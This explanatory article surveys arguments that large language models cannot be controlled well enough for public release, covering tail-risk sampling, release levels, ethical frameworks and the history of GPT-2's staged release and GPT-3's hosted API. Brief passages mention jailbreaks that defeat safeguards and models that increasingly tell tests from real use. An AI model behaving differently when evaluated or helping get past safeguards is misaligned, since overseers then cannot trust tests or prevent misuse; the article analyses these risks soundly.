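# Arguments that large language models could not be controlled well enough for public release, and how developers responded

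## The argument against public release and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since 2019 some critics, researchers and developers have argued that such models should not be released to the public, because companies cannot reliably stop the models from producing harmful text or helping people do harm. In an early case, in February 2019, the American company OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 but at first published only the smallest of four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. People have raised the same objection to many later models. Some developers responded by withholding their models, while others published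 them for anyone to download.

In this dispute, "release" means making a model usable by people outside the company, whether by download or through the company's servers, even if only a small group of selected users has access. "Control" means the developer's ability to prevent a model from producing or helping with anything the developer has ruled out. Control is a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement is about how much a company needs before it may release a model.

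### How developers make a model, and why bad answers remain possible

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, much of it text from the internet, and after each error a training program adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a "base model" that can continue almost any kind of text, including threats, invented medical advice and instructions for crimes, because the internet contains all of those. Developers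 filter out some of this material beforehand, but the filters make mistakes, and whether a passage is harmful often depends on who is reading it and why.

A base model continues text and does not dependably answer requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method that became standard. OpenAI first trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, to imitate sample answers written by people. People then compared several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reward in further training, which made answers like the preferred ones more probable. Human judges found the resulting model's answers more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints more reliably.

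"More reliably" is about as much as the method can promise, for a reason that lies in the arithmetic. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

P(answer | request) = P(w₁ | request) × P(w₂ | request, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | request, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The formula behind each factor never gives exactly zero, so every possible answer keeps some probability. Fine-tuning can make a bomb recipe extremely improbable. But the system draws its words at random according to these probabilities, and with enough draws the improbable turns up. (Some systems discard the least probable words before drawing. That helps less than one might hope, since a harmful answer need not contain any unusual word.)

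*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small, safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests that were worded without trickery. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The share rose from 16.6% to 99.5% for the least resistant model and from 0.3% to 17.9% for the most resistant, Olmo-3-7B.

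An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its errors may account for part of the rise. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then over 10,000 draws per request it would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge errs far less often than that, at least on plain refusals. It still seems safe to conclude that for many requests the probability of a harmful answer is small but above zero.

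Tests before release can easily miss probabilities of that size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that a typical test set holds hundreds or thousands of requests, while a public service handles billions a day. They try to predict risk at larger scales by measuring how the risk of the riskiest requests rises as a small test grows, then extending the curve. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is a good result, but a billion requests is about 11,000 times as many as 90,000.

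Users can also cause failures deliberately with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer's safeguards should prevent. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf (2023) proved within a theoretical model that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt will still bring it out. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards have become harder in practice but still succeed at a high rate. They add that human approval is a flawed guide to good behaviour because people also reward flattery.

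### What counts as release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, but critics and developers often argue as if a model were either public or private.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Examples in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish | Gopher, Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use weaker versions first and stronger ones later | GPT-2 |
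| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's website or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (a connection for other software) | Send requests from their own programs | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights on their own machines | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | GPT-J, BLOOM |

A company that hosts a model can log requests, limit their number, close an account or shut down the whole service. It loses these powers once other people have the weights. Nobody can recall the files, and users can remove the safeguards. Solaiman weighs this loss of control against the drawbacks of closed systems: outsiders cannot audit them, and a few rich companies decide how they behave.

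The levels are less distinct than they look in a table. Staged release is a schedule for moving through the other levels, and that schedule may not hold. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Sources also disagree about which models are fully open. Solaiman classifies BLOOM, a model from a worldwide group of researchers, as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues place it one level below because its licence forbids certain uses.

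A more serious difficulty is that most people may be unable to use a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on resourcing (the money and machines a user needs), technical usability (the skill needed) and utility (what the model is good for, and in which languages). Running Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware required at least $200,000 worth of graphics chips at early-2025 prices. Using GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released, required only an account and a few dollars.

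Which form of release is more dangerous depends on who uses the model. An unskilled fraudster can do more with an inexpensive chat service than with downloadable model weights he cannot run. A skilled and well-funded group may prefer the weights, because nobody monitors what it does with them. Critics of "public release" therefore need to specify which users they are worried about.

### The argument and its missing premise

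Stripped to its premises, the argument runs:

1. Language models can cause serious harm.
2. Their developers cannot reliably prevent it.
3. Some of the harm falls on people who never accepted the risk.
4. Developers can withhold their models.
5. Therefore releasing the models is wrong.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because the same reasoning would also rule out selling cars. Cars cause serious harm that carmakers cannot reliably prevent, pedestrians never agreed to the risk, and nobody is obliged to sell cars. Yet *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives driving as an example of a risk to others that people accept as reasonable. The argument needs a further premise about when a risk is too great to impose, and critics of release differ over what that premise is.

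Some would fill the gap with the rule that release is wrong when its expected harms exceed its expected benefits. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) takes a similar view, advising companies to stop a deployment if they cannot reduce its risks to an acceptable level. Anyone who weighs harms against benefits must accept release when the benefits are greater, and the result depends heavily on whose losses are counted. *RADE* (2026), a proposed method of accounting for language models in use, warns that if an operator counts only its own refunds, fines and legal costs, a system can look efficient because the people it harms are cheap to compensate.

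Others object that release wrongs particular people, even if it does more good than harm overall. Chatbot users have at least chosen to use the technology, unlike a pensioner who receives a fraudulent letter that a chatbot helped to write. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers believe people have a right against being put at risk of harm as well as a right against harm itself. Van de Poel (2015) reaches a similar conclusion in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, which treats a new technology as an experiment on society that must, like a medical trial, respect its subjects' autonomy and treat them justly. Large benefits to other people do not answer this objection, just as they would not excuse testing a drug on unwitting patients.

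A strict right against risk forbids nearly everything, including driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A critic who relies on the right has to explain why chatbots differ from cars. A possible answer is that most people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from it, but many victims of fraud now use chatbots too.

A precautionary version of the argument holds that if nobody knows the probabilities, nobody can calculate the risk, so the model should not be released yet. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described the critics of spring 2023 in roughly these terms, saying they objected that companies were releasing models without first assessing the risks in a transparent and auditable way. The standard answer is that the same ignorance also weakens the case for waiting. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, grant that the harm from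 asbestos and DDT took a long time to appear, but deny that such uncertainty justifies rejecting new technologies outright. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

A middle position is to release a model as an experiment. According to *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, anyone who introduces a technology as a genuine experiment must monitor its effects closely and be able to stop the experiment. A developer can meet both conditions with a hosted model, at least in principle, but has no way to end the experiment if the model is downloadable.

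The argument also assumes that developers can withhold their models. Organisations do hold back AI systems, and *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of systems that were abandoned or never built, lists ethical concerns among the reasons. But a company decides only about its own model. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that by early 2022 most groups that trained large language models did not release them, mainly citing the harm that public access might cause. The research collective EleutherAI disagreed and published GPT-NeoX-20B, to its knowledge the largest model of its type that anyone had released. If someone else will publish a similar model next year, withholding one only delays public access, and those who favour withholding have to show that the delay is useful.

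### What developers are supposed to control

The claim that developers lack control covers at least three problems. The first is that the model states falsehoods or insults people when nobody asked it to. The second is misuse, where a person seeks help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon. The third is that the model itself may take actions that neither the user nor the developer wanted. This matters most for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

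A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another, because they call for different evidence. An average error rate is mostly enough to judge falsehoods, since users are not trying to produce them. It is nearly useless for judging misuse, because an attacker looks for the weakest point and needs to find it only once. For conduct, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

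Critics also disagree about whether developers are unable to prevent harm or have simply not done so. An article from Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, endorses the view of the campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin that the designers do not know how to prevent it. Mozilla Foundation's *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, which summarises an essay that Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji wrote for *WIRED* in December 2022, blames the harm on "their builders' choices". A more careful company could release a model responsibly if Birhane and Raji are right, but not if Harris and Raskin are.

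### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a model gives one harmful answer in every 100,000, and that the public gets a billion answers from it each day:

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 harmful answers a day

Now add a filter, a second model that reads each answer and stops 99% of the harmful ones:

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 harmful answers a day

That is 36,500 a year. To get down to one a day, the filter would have to stop 99.99%.

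Angell and colleagues do the same sum in a footnote, with a million queries a day and a probability of one in a million, and get one harmful answer a day. (That is the average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, and their footnote runs the two together.)

The calculation treats harmful answers as accidents, which makes the filter look more effective than it is. A user who has found a request that the model will answer can keep repeating it. If the filter misses 1% of such answers, and each attempt is independent of the last, 69 attempts give him an even chance of getting at least one through. There is also no single rate of harmful answers, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. The filter also blocks harmless answers. If it wrongly stops one in 1,000, it blocks about a million of them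 a day in order to catch 9,900 harmful ones.

Even a perfectly accurate count of 100 would not settle whether release is wrong. For that one needs something like

net value = B − N × p × (1 − f) × (d − d₀)

where B is the day's benefits, N the number of answers, p the share of them that are harmful, f the share of harmful answers that the filter stops, d the average damage when a harmful answer gets through, and d₀ the damage that would have happened without the model. Leave d₀ at zero for a moment. If each of the 100 answers does $10 of damage, the daily loss is $1,000, and release pays as long as the average answer is worth more than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If each does $10 million of damage, the loss is a billion dollars a day and the average answer must be worth more than a dollar. The error rate is identical in the two cases. Severity does all the work.

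The term d₀ can matter just as much. A swindler who would have written the same letter by hand adds almost nothing to the total. This is the idea behind marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond the harm people could already do.

A favourable total also does not show who bears the harm, which concerns people who think that release wrongs third parties. *RADE* tries to address part of their concern by placing harm to people who never accepted the risk in a separate class of severe failures by default.

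### What researchers thought in 2022

Specialists were divided on the ethics of release before ChatGPT appeared. In May and June 2022, some months earlier, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that language models come from, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. Of those who took a side, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that "can easily be used in harmful ways". On average, respondents predicted that 57% would agree. Women agreed more often than men, by 74% to 53%. Solaiman later gave the overall figure as "about half", which is a little low.

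The results cover 327 people, about 5% of the researchers who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the field's professional association, and Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard of the survey. Michael and colleagues concede that the statement is vague, since an answer may depend on how easy the misuse is and how the developer releases the system. The statement also leaves out whether the developer could prevent the misuse. The survey is better evidence that researchers felt some responsibility for what others did with their work than that they opposed any particular release. Only 41% agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of such systems, so some of those who thought careless release unethical did not want a law against it.

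### The main replies

Some developers accepted the argument and kept their models to themselves. The others, and their defenders, have given these answers:

- Publish weaker versions first, and study what people do with them before publishing stronger ones (staged release).
- Keep the weights, and let people use the model only through servers where the company can monitor, limit or end that use (hosted access).
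- Combine training, filters and account bans, so that one safeguard stops what another misses.
- Count only the harm that a release adds to what people could already do (marginal risk).
- Publish the model openly, because, as EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* contends, more people can then do safety research on it.
- Distrust the alternative, since *GPT-NeoX-20B* considers the companies and governments that can afford to train such models far likelier to do large-scale harm than a random individual.
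- Put the rules and the liability on harmful applications and leave the models alone, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) recommends.
- Release successive models early and correct them from what use reveals, on the ground that nobody learns to control a model in a laboratory (iterative deployment).

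## GPT-2 and GPT-3: staged release and hosted access

OpenAI tried two of these replies within sixteen months. It published GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and in June 2020 it began offering GPT-3 only through its own servers. Other people copied GPT-2 within months, so holding it back gained little time. GPT-3 was far harder to copy, so OpenAI had nearly two years to find out how much control it had over a model it hosted itself.

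### The announcement of February 2019

GPT-2 learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. Its largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a news story that stayed on topic and added an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. In its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI reported that about half of the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

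OpenAI feared that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, impersonation, online abuse, spam and phishing. People already did all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a program that writes passable text would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run. It released the smallest version with a technical paper and the code for generating text, but withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code.

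Withholding models was OpenAI's only real control, because GPT-2 was a downloadable base model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the licence, OpenAI asked users to behave "responsibly" and to label machine-written text. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, Shevlane reports knowing of no attempt to enforce the licence.

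Some of those interviews were with OpenAI staff. One senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him in 2018 not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year he was generating fake stories about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, some of them convincing at the first attempt. Cameron also mentioned two motives that had less to do with GPT-2 itself. OpenAI wanted to make a symbolic break with the habit of publishing everything, before more dangerous models arrived. It also wanted to speak first, because a Google team had just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related design, and Cameron did not expect Google to dwell on the dangers.

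### Four sizes in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reasons for releasing this size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the smallest size but much less so than the largest; many groups could already train something similar |
| 20 August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications and no malicious ones |
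| 5 November | 1,558 million | Readers found its text barely more credible than the previous size's; no strong evidence of misuse; detection researchers would benefit |

(OpenAI at first gave the sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and 1.5 billion, and some accounts still use those figures.)

The February announcement did not mention stages. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it introduced the term "staged release" in May. When it wrote in November that it had kept to its "original staged release plan", it somewhat overstated what it had announced in February.

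The August release is the hardest to understand, because OpenAI released a model twice the size of the last one in the same post where it said that new research on how convincing people found synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) explains that the company had looked for malicious use and found none, while other people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and answer medical questions. OpenAI therefore gave more weight to how people were using the model than to evidence of how they could misuse it. That is defensible as long as the developer can see how people use the model.

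### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show, much as a disinformation team would. For the final release, the Cornell researchers ran another survey, asking people to rate the credibility of text from different sizes of the model out of ten. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest.

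OpenAI took the last difference, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish. That inference is weaker than it looks, because in May the company had said that the largest model's advantage was the ease of getting coherent text out of it, which a credibility score does not measure. If one model needs ten attempts to produce a believable article and another needs two, their best articles may score the same, but the second takes much less work to use. The scores do show that most of the largest model's credibility was already available to the public, because since May anybody had been able to download a model that scored 6.07.

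Automatic detection was OpenAI's main hope for a defence, but it fell short. Its detector recognised about 95% of text from the largest model. In a hypothetical case where 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flagged posts would be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten. OpenAI had written in August that a working system probably needs 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It added that fine-tuning a model makes its text harder to recognise, and that forgers can vary how they sample words from the model. Publishing the detector also let forgers test their text against it.

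Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for them. Detection software did poorly on this text too, though it could give an expert grounds for suspicion. The experiment shows that an extremist group could use GPT-2 in this way, but it is no evidence that any group did, or that one would have gained much over writing its own propaganda.

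By November, OpenAI had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It called this "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Because the model could be downloaded, OpenAI had to search the internet for traces of misuse, and a competent spammer leaves few. The lack of traces therefore rules out little more than clumsy misuse on a large scale.

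### The charge of publicity

Many researchers read the February announcement as advertising. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, so reporters had tried GPT-2 before most scientists could, and some of the stories were lurid. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay that asked the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8, and so it was dangerous now. (The joke picked one of GPT-2's smallest gains. On another test in OpenAI's announcement, the measure of how badly a model predicts text fell from 99 to 8.6.)

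In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe took the charge of publicity-seeking seriously. He had interned at OpenAI and knew some of the people involved, but he granted that it had courted the press and that, as it was then a non-profit, it could expect more coverage to bring more donations. He argued that outsiders cannot know OpenAI's main motive, and that misuse deserves attention even if the motive was greed.

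The question of motive is hard to settle because, as Shevlane points out, a powerful new ability usually earns scientific credit as well as causing alarm, so a laboratory cannot warn about its own work without seeming to boast. An honest laboratory would publish much the same announcement as a vain one. Cameron's recollections fit both readings. His colleagues worried about the model months before there was any press attention, but they also wanted to make a gesture and to be the first to speak.

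GPT-3 is a somewhat better test of whether OpenAI used danger mainly to win headlines. According to Cameron, OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months and then deliberately made it "a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The company published no blog post to introduce it. A laboratory mainly seeking headlines would hardly have passed up the chance to publicize a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2. But by then OpenAI had taken a billion dollars from Microsoft and had a product on the way, so it had less need of headlines about a paper.

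In any case the charge does not bear on whether release was safe. A company can exaggerate a danger that is real.

### Open science and the argument from detection

AI researchers normally published their code and weights with their papers, and they had good reasons. Others could check the results, and a model with a billion parameters has far more quirks than its makers can describe in an eight-page paper. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing GPT-2 because that side of the debate had so far received little thoughtful input, but it left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

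The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* responded to comparisons of GPT-2 with Photoshop by arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

OpenAI compromised by sharing the larger models with selected partners under a legal agreement, while everyone else had to wait. By August it had four partners: Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon (which studied bias), and the University of Texas at Austin (which studied detection). One of Shevlane's interviewees, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought that the field learned what a model could do through open publication. But he also recognized that by the time this process has shown a model can be misused, everyone already has access to it.

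Rowan Zellers made the most developed case against withholding such models. In late May 2019 his team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model much like GPT-2 but trained to write fake news. The user supplies a headline and a web address, and Grover writes an article to fit. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. The team then adapted the same models to judge whether Grover or a person had written an article. Zellers concluded that researchers need strong generators to build strong detectors, and that not releasing them was the greatest danger, because adversaries would build their own and face no defence.

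Another interviewee was unconvinced, and doubted that wide access to early nuclear technology would have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane asked Zellers why handing out 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests would not make the world safer. Zellers replied that one should give the guns to researchers. This is a fair answer, but it supports access for researchers, not publication for everyone. Zellers himself held back the largest Grover at first and sent it to people who emailed him, after looking up their names on Google. He also accepted that detectors protect nobody until websites install them and readers care about the result.

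OpenAI moved partly towards his position in November, when it published the full GPT-2 and said it was doing so to help people detect the model's output.

### The replications of 2019

The most damaging objection was that anyone competent could rebuild GPT-2. OpenAI had acknowledged this in February, and claimed only that its strategy would initially limit who did so and give the field time for discussion. A New York University professor told the press that one person with enough computing power could rebuild the model in a month or two.

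Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, tried. He announced in June that he had replicated the largest model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. The work had taken him about 200 hours, with tools he had never used before and about $43,000 worth of computing that Google gave him free. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, called him and described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. What mattered was whether laboratories learned to respect one another's caution before the models became dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. (It turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

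Other developers published large models while OpenAI was withholding its own. On 20 August OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a model the size of the largest GPT-2. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied computer science at Brown University, published their own version. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing, mostly on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought that a patient person could reproduce the model for under $10,000. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, whose users could ask for text in the style of a conspiracy forum, and Zellers's team released the largest version of Grover.

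Leahy, the Brown pair, Zellers's team and Salesforce all used Google's computing service. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted papers that showed off its chips. Google, a much larger company than OpenAI, therefore had a commercial reason to help people rebuild GPT-2 while OpenAI was holding it back.

Many laboratories cooperated. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs matched OpenAI's release schedule, although AI21 thought the risk was overstated. The chipmaker NVIDIA withheld the weights of a model five times the size of GPT-2, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it cited the restraint of others as proof that coordination was "difficult, but possible". But restraint works only if every group able to build a model withholds it. If ten groups can build a model and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping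 it private, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that delayed the availability of a comparable downloadable model by four to seven months. From September onwards, withholding the largest GPT-2 did not deprive forgers of anything important. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the decision to publish it, while OpenAI stressed the value of completing a test case in its announcement.

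OpenAI's remaining defence was that the staged release had been practice. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought that staged release had done little for a model so easy to copy but might be useful as a precedent. This defence is hard to refute, but it justifies only a temporary inconvenience to researchers, not withholding a model for years.

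### GPT-3 behind a server

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and training it took more than a hundred times as much computation as training GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on the model in May 2020. In June it opened an API that let approved customers build the model into their own software without receiving the weights.

Safety was only one reason OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API. Cameron remembered that the API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who then noticed that it might be good enough to sell and would please Microsoft. A colleague, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw it as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". Shevlane avoids claiming that the company planned it as a safety measure. Technical changes also made hosted access more practical. Few people had machines that could run a model as large as GPT-3, and they had less need of their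 own copy because it could often pick up a task from an instruction and a few examples in the request, while GPT-2 had needed fine-tuning for many of the same tasks.

Hosting gave OpenAI powers that it had lacked in 2019:

- It reviewed each customer's application before launch, and could ask for changes or cut off access.
- It ran classifiers over the text to look for forbidden uses, such as political propaganda. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read.
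- It set quotas and by default showed only the five likeliest next words or word fragments, which made it harder to train a copy of GPT-3 on its output.
- It could change the rules as it learned how people used the model.

In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI detected this through its monitoring and had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained about privacy and false alarms, such as the filter flagging the phrase "8-year-old laptop". But hosting GPT-3 had let OpenAI find and act on an abuse it had not predicted while keeping the model in service, which nobody could have done with GPT-2.

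OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the other case. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate, had a doctoral student with access to the model run his requests, and posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them. He wrote the titles and opening sentences, chose among five to ten versions and edited very little. One article reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr ended the experiment after two weeks, without any intervention from OpenAI. A classifier on OpenAI's servers could not detect the deception, because it lay in where he posted the text and not in the text itself.

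### Structured access

Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access". The developer keeps the model, and people use it remotely within limits the developer sets. He argues that the two releases differed in kind, because OpenAI treated GPT-2 as information and handed over copies of it, but treated GPT-3 as a tool that people could operate from a distance.

The distinction matters because a language model that can write a short story can also write a phishing email, and nobody can separate the harmless abilities from the harmful ones. Microsoft once tried to limit misuse of a chatbot prone to offensive remarks by publishing the model without the code needed to generate text from it. The model was useless without that code, but users could find a replacement online and gain full use of it. Staged release has a similar flaw, since a smaller model is worse at legitimate work as well as at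 fraud. Hosting the model on a server lets the developer judge each use separately. The developer can approve a grammar checker and refuse an application that posts on social media, even though both run on the same weights.

Hosted access also eases the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that society tends to learn what a technology does only once it is too late to reverse it. OpenAI could not undo any stage of GPT-2's release, so it had to predict what people would do with a larger model from the behaviour of a smaller one. The prediction was bound to be poor where it mattered, because a larger model is worth withholding only if people can do more with it than with the smaller one. With GPT-3, the company could watch people use the strongest version and withdraw permission afterwards. It had a reason to hesitate, because banning a use it had already approved would hurt paying customers.

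OpenAI's rules for using GPT-3 depended on there being no equivalent model to download. Robin worried that an open copy would undercut them, particularly among the least scrupulous users. Cameron thought OpenAI's lead was "a year, at best". No open equivalent had appeared by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, and Cohere and AI21 Labs were selling access to similar models under similar rules. The objection that others could replicate the model was right about GPT-2, but wrong about GPT-3 for as long as training cost too much for most people.

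### Power and scrutiny

Only a small number of companies could afford such models, and hosted access let one of them, OpenAI, decide what its customers were allowed to build. Its rules covered subjects including medical diagnosis, adult content and the sorting of tweets by political sentiment. An interviewee who worked on language models observed that the company was taking responsibility for how everyone used its model. Robin expected a long-term trend towards "a small number of corporate and government actors" with a large lead. OpenAI's ability to enforce its rules will do little to reassure critics who consider powerful institutions more dangerous than individual fraudsters.

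The complaint about scrutiny is only partly fair. Scientists can learn little about a model's inner workings through an API compared with a download, and only OpenAI could see what all its customers were doing. But for many researchers, the API should be compared with the partnerships of 2019. When Zellers's colleagues asked for GPT-2, OpenAI offered them a demonstration of a smaller version whose settings they could not change. The API later gave many more people access to the largest GPT-3, including some of its probabilities and eventually fine-tuning, without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy. Even Leahy, by then releasing open models with EleutherAI, agreed that an API was more open in some ways than weights that most people could not run.

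Shevlane named the idea he is assessing, so he is not a neutral judge of it. His interviews are unusually candid, but they cannot show how often OpenAI's monitoring failed. Porr revealed what he had done, but anyone who passed off GPT-3's writing as human work for profit had good reason to hide it.

### How the fears and criticisms fared

OpenAI's fear was premature for GPT-2, but the company correctly saw where the technology was going. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda came to light in 2019, even after replications made the delay pointless. But a year and a half after the announcement, Porr fooled a forum full of programmers with a successor model and very little work. OpenAI's wish to set a precedent has also held up better than its critics expected, since developers have continued to withhold models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

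The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity remains unproven. The open-science objection was stronger than OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI's restrictive access terms helped to defeat its own policy, because Zellers's team and the two Brown researchers both built their models after failing to get adequate access to GPT-2. The evidence from 2019 did not support the claim that publishing generators would yield a reliable defence, since the best detectors were still wrong far too often to use alone.

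Another criticism is that neither staged release nor hosted access could stop the idea behind GPT-3 from spreading. The paper showed anyone who read it that a familiar design becomes much more capable when it is simply made larger. Laboratories in several countries, including China, soon built similar models. Leahy thought that 99.9% of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". His figure is rhetorical, but Cameron had similar worries at the time. He told Shevlane that delaying the paper was one of the few things OpenAI could do about them, but that a delay of months "doesn't really count".

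## The Stochastic Parrots paper and the dispute at Google

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of what malicious people might do with it. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, raised an earlier question, which was whether anybody should be building ever larger language models at all. Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major worked at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, and Google had parted with both of them by the time the paper came out in March 2021. (Mitchell signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".)

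### The argument

"Stochastic Parrots" presents no experiments of its own and bases its argument on other people's findings. It begins with training data, which developers were collecting faster than anyone could examine it. Google's language model BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, and GPT-3 on 570. At about six bytes a word, GPT-3's training data contained some 95 billion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day more than 2,000 years to read. The paper uses the term "documentation debt" for datasets that nobody documented while assembling them and that are now too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, people harmed by a model cannot trace the fault or hold anyone responsible.

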